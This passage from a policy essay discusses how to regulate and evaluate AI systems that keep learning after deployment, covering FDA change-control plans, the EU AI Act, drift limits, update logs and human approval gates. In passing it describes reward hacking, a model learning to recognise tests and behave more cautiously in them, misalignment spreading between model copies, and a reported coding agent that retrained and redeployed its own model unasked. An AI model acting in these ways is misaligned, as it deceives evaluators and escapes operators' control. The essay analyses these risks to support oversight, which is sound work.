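Fibresolve changes only when its maker releases a new version. DBLG2, an app that controls insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes, also learns while patients use it. Every five minutes the app calculates how much insulin the pump should deliver, and a self-learning module adjusts its settings using the patient's past glucose levels and insulin doses. The FDA approved the app and its change control plan on 19 December 2025 (FDA clearance letter, 2025).

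FDA cleared the module as part of the product, while the plan covers later changes, which the letter doesn't list. Other parts of the app limit the harm from a bad adjustment. An alarm sounds if the patient's glucose falls below 55 milligrams per decilitre, and the app returns to a pre-programmed pattern of insulin delivery if automatic control fails. The learning signal is also much closer to the intended outcome than a thumbs-up is, since glucose is close to what the doctor wants to control.

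### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or form part of a medical device. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market and again after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

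For systems that keep learning, the Act has an exception much like the American plan. A change isn't substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This can include performance changes caused by learning from users, but only within the limits the provider assessed.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed these limits must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain a recruitment system every month. Or it might promise to use the same kinds of data, keep accuracy above 90% and keep the gap between demographic groups below 3 percentage points. The first description would cover almost any monthly update, so it would give the public little protection. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

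Some ordinary updates are hard to classify as substantial modifications or not. An employer might retrain a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes how it treats different groups. The employer might lower the cut-off for the shortlist without changing the model, or the vendor might replace the language model with a newer one. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming.

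An approved update can also cause problems in another system that nobody has changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates a patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for an alarm after the operation. Suppose the first program's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, and some patients who used to score 0.30 now score 0.25. If the second program treats only scores of 0.30 and above as high risk, those patients will get a looser alarm threshold. Each maker may have followed the rules, but nobody has approved the combined effect.

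Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. For example, if a recruitment system ranks one group too low, the employer will interview fewer people from that group. If the system then learns from who got the job, its bias will seem to have been correct. The employer could break this loop by interviewing a random sample of applicants regardless of rank, much as a random audit does for other rewards.

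This duty may not cover every reward hack. Composer's broken tool calls, for example, exploited a fault in the reward channel but weren't clearly biased outputs. An ordinary coding assistant also falls outside the Act's high-risk categories.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those covered by product regulation by 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, lists the original deadline for the first group as 2 August 2026. Until the rules apply, there will be little evidence of how regulators interpret the exception for learning systems.

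### When an evaluation describes an old version

General-purpose models have no single intended use, so acceptable changes are harder to define in advance. Developers and government institutes instead test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that such a test loses its value as the model learns, because people no longer use the version evaluators tested.

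The argument holds even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a coding assistant passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers, whose questions teach it more about exploiting software. Others object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason for asking. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even when the reason isn't legitimate. It might also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

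Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so if learning can erase a model's old skills, it can erase its refusals too. An old evaluation may still hold after an update. For example, a hundred updates that improve code completion may leave the model's knowledge of biology almost unchanged. But evaluators can't know this without testing it again or having some reason to expect it.

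The initiative suggests limiting drift, logging updates, separating the stable parts of a system from the parts that learn, and certifying the system continuously. It acknowledges that none of these measures is fully developed.

A drift limit requires the model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version. Comparing each new version with the tested one is safer and takes much less work than comparing it with the previous one. Suppose the tested version refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator would need more than 300,000 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between consecutive versions. If the limit were 2 points below the tested version's rate, the model would reach it after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace. Detecting that 2-point difference would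 take only about 1,100 requests per version.

It isn't obvious how to measure a model's distance from the tested version, though, since a model that has learned a new programming language has also moved away from it. For most measures, it makes sense for exceeding the limit to trigger a new evaluation rather than an automatic rollback. Evaluators also need to keep the original safety standards after each new evaluation, so that resetting the baseline doesn't allow a further decline in safety.

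An update log records the data the agent learned from, the version of the reward code in use and the checkpoint the update produced. It can help investigators find the source of a fault. However, even a complete list of training examples doesn't show what the model learned from them, so a log is more useful for investigating an update than for deciding whether to approve it.

Scheduled re-evaluation would catch changes that the drift measures miss, but a weekly test would still leave about 34 updates between tests at Cursor's pace. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every step, especially if it learns separately for each user. They propose running copies through long periods of simulated use before release, pausing their learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to train monitors that forecast how the deployed system will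 change. Pausing matters because a model that kept learning during a test might learn to pass it without becoming safer.

These forecasts may be unreliable, because small differences in what two copies experience could grow into large differences in behaviour, as small errors do in a long-range weather forecast. Developers cannot rule this out by testing more copies, though a single pair that diverges would confirm it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest that developers stop a system from learning beyond the period over which they can predict its behaviour, and install circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when that behaviour becomes unpredictable.

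Evaluators would have less to retest if a system's stable parts were separate from the parts that learn. DBLG2's alarm and fallback pattern are a simple example. A language model is harder to divide this way, because nobody knows how to confine its refusals to one set of weights. A developer can freeze the original weights and train a small addition, but the model's answers depend on both, so the addition can still weaken a refusal. A separate filter that doesn't learn from users is easier to keep stable, though it only catches what its designers anticipated.

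### Updates that people can read and limit

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes updates in two ways, both matters of degree. An update process is unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested, and bounded if it can't. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, as with text notes, and opaque if they can't, as with most changes to weights.

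| | Legible | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A page of notes with a fixed maximum length | A small addition to the weights with a cap on its effect |
| Unbounded | Notes that grow for years | Unlimited changes to all the weights |

Suppose a coding assistant learns to skip tests when a user seems to be in a hurry. If it stores this habit as a note, a reviewer can read and reject it, and know that the agent no longer has it. If it stores the habit in its weights, the reviewer has to discover it from the assistant's behaviour, and deleting the conversations that taught it won't remove it. A bound on updates limits how bad any unseen change can be, and reviewers can test the worst cases within the bound once instead of after each update.

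Notes that look harmless can still add up to a harmful change, and months of memories are hard to recreate in a test. Notes are also easy to copy from one agent to another. Restricting an agent to notes can prevent useful learning as well. For example, Fallah and colleagues' model resisted attacks far better after weight updates than after learning in context. Still, an operator who needs people to approve changes has a good reason to try notes first and update weights only where doing so brings a clear benefit.

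### What developers have promised

Developers' published safety frameworks mostly require a new assessment when a model becomes much more capable, not whenever its weights change. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute in risky areas, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. At Cursor's pace, a model would get nearly 900 updates in six months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers unexpectedly large gains from small updates, and changes in deployment that mean a model's earlier safety reports no longer apply.

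These rules suit occasional releases and catastrophic abilities. They might not require a new assessment of an assistant that had slowly become more flattering or started to hide bugs, because neither change involves a large gain in capability. A rule based on capability also works only if somebody measures each version to see whether it has crossed the threshold.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers how a model that behaves well in tests might acquire bad goals in an unusual situation during use, then pass them to other copies through shared code, memory or future training. Of the reports it discusses from five developers, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly addressed this possibility. Redwood Research largely agreed with that analysis but was concerned that Anthropic hadn't carried it through to its overall risk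 assessment. It recommends that risk reports consider whether a model's motivations will stay stable throughout deployment.

### What people can realistically approve

A person can't review every update to a product like Composer by reading the data that goes into it. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens. One billion tokens is about 750 million words, which would take one person about 25 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. Even then, the reader wouldn't know how the update had changed the model.

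If reviewers see only a short summary of each update, approval may become routine. Suppose a system gets about 1,800 updates a year and one in 200 is bad. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time but will let through about nine bad updates a year. An operator can test for this by occasionally submitting an update with a known fault and recording whether reviewers reject it. Reviewers also need the authority to delay a launch even when the numbers look good. OpenAI's testers lacked that authority in practice when they had doubts about GPT-4o.

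More demanding approval can also discourage makers from updating their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead European makers to sell devices with a static model, which can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. The proposed reform would allow change control plans under EU medical device law, but such plans only help with changes that the maker can foresee, which almost by definition excludes a newly discovered reward hack.

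Delay also leaves known faults in place. The FDA cleared DBLG2 about eight months after receiving the application. A repair to an existing product might take much less time, but if it took as long, a fault that spoiled 1,000 of a product's million daily requests would spoil about 249,000 before the repair was approved.

A change that only reduces risk should require less approval. Staff should be able to pause learning or restore an approved version at once and explain the decision afterwards. FDA's guidance prompts makers to consider criteria for rolling back an update, and settling those criteria in advance saves time when something goes wrong. A new reward formula needs tests and a second opinion even when the repair is urgent, because it may introduce a new hack while fixing the old one.

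For routine updates, people can approve the limits and tests and let an automatic gate apply them. They can then review updates that come close to a limit, a random sample of the rest, and any changes to the reward, tests or limits. If a product's mistakes could cause serious injury, someone outside the company should also approve the limits and tests, since the developer benefits from setting them loosely. For a code-completion tool whose suggestions programmers can easily reject, internal approval and public reporting may be enough.

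All of this requires that no update can reach users without passing the gate. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent with access to its model's weights and a way to deploy them had retrained and replaced its own model without being asked. Operators should therefore keep permission to train a model separate from permission to deploy it, and give the agent neither by default.
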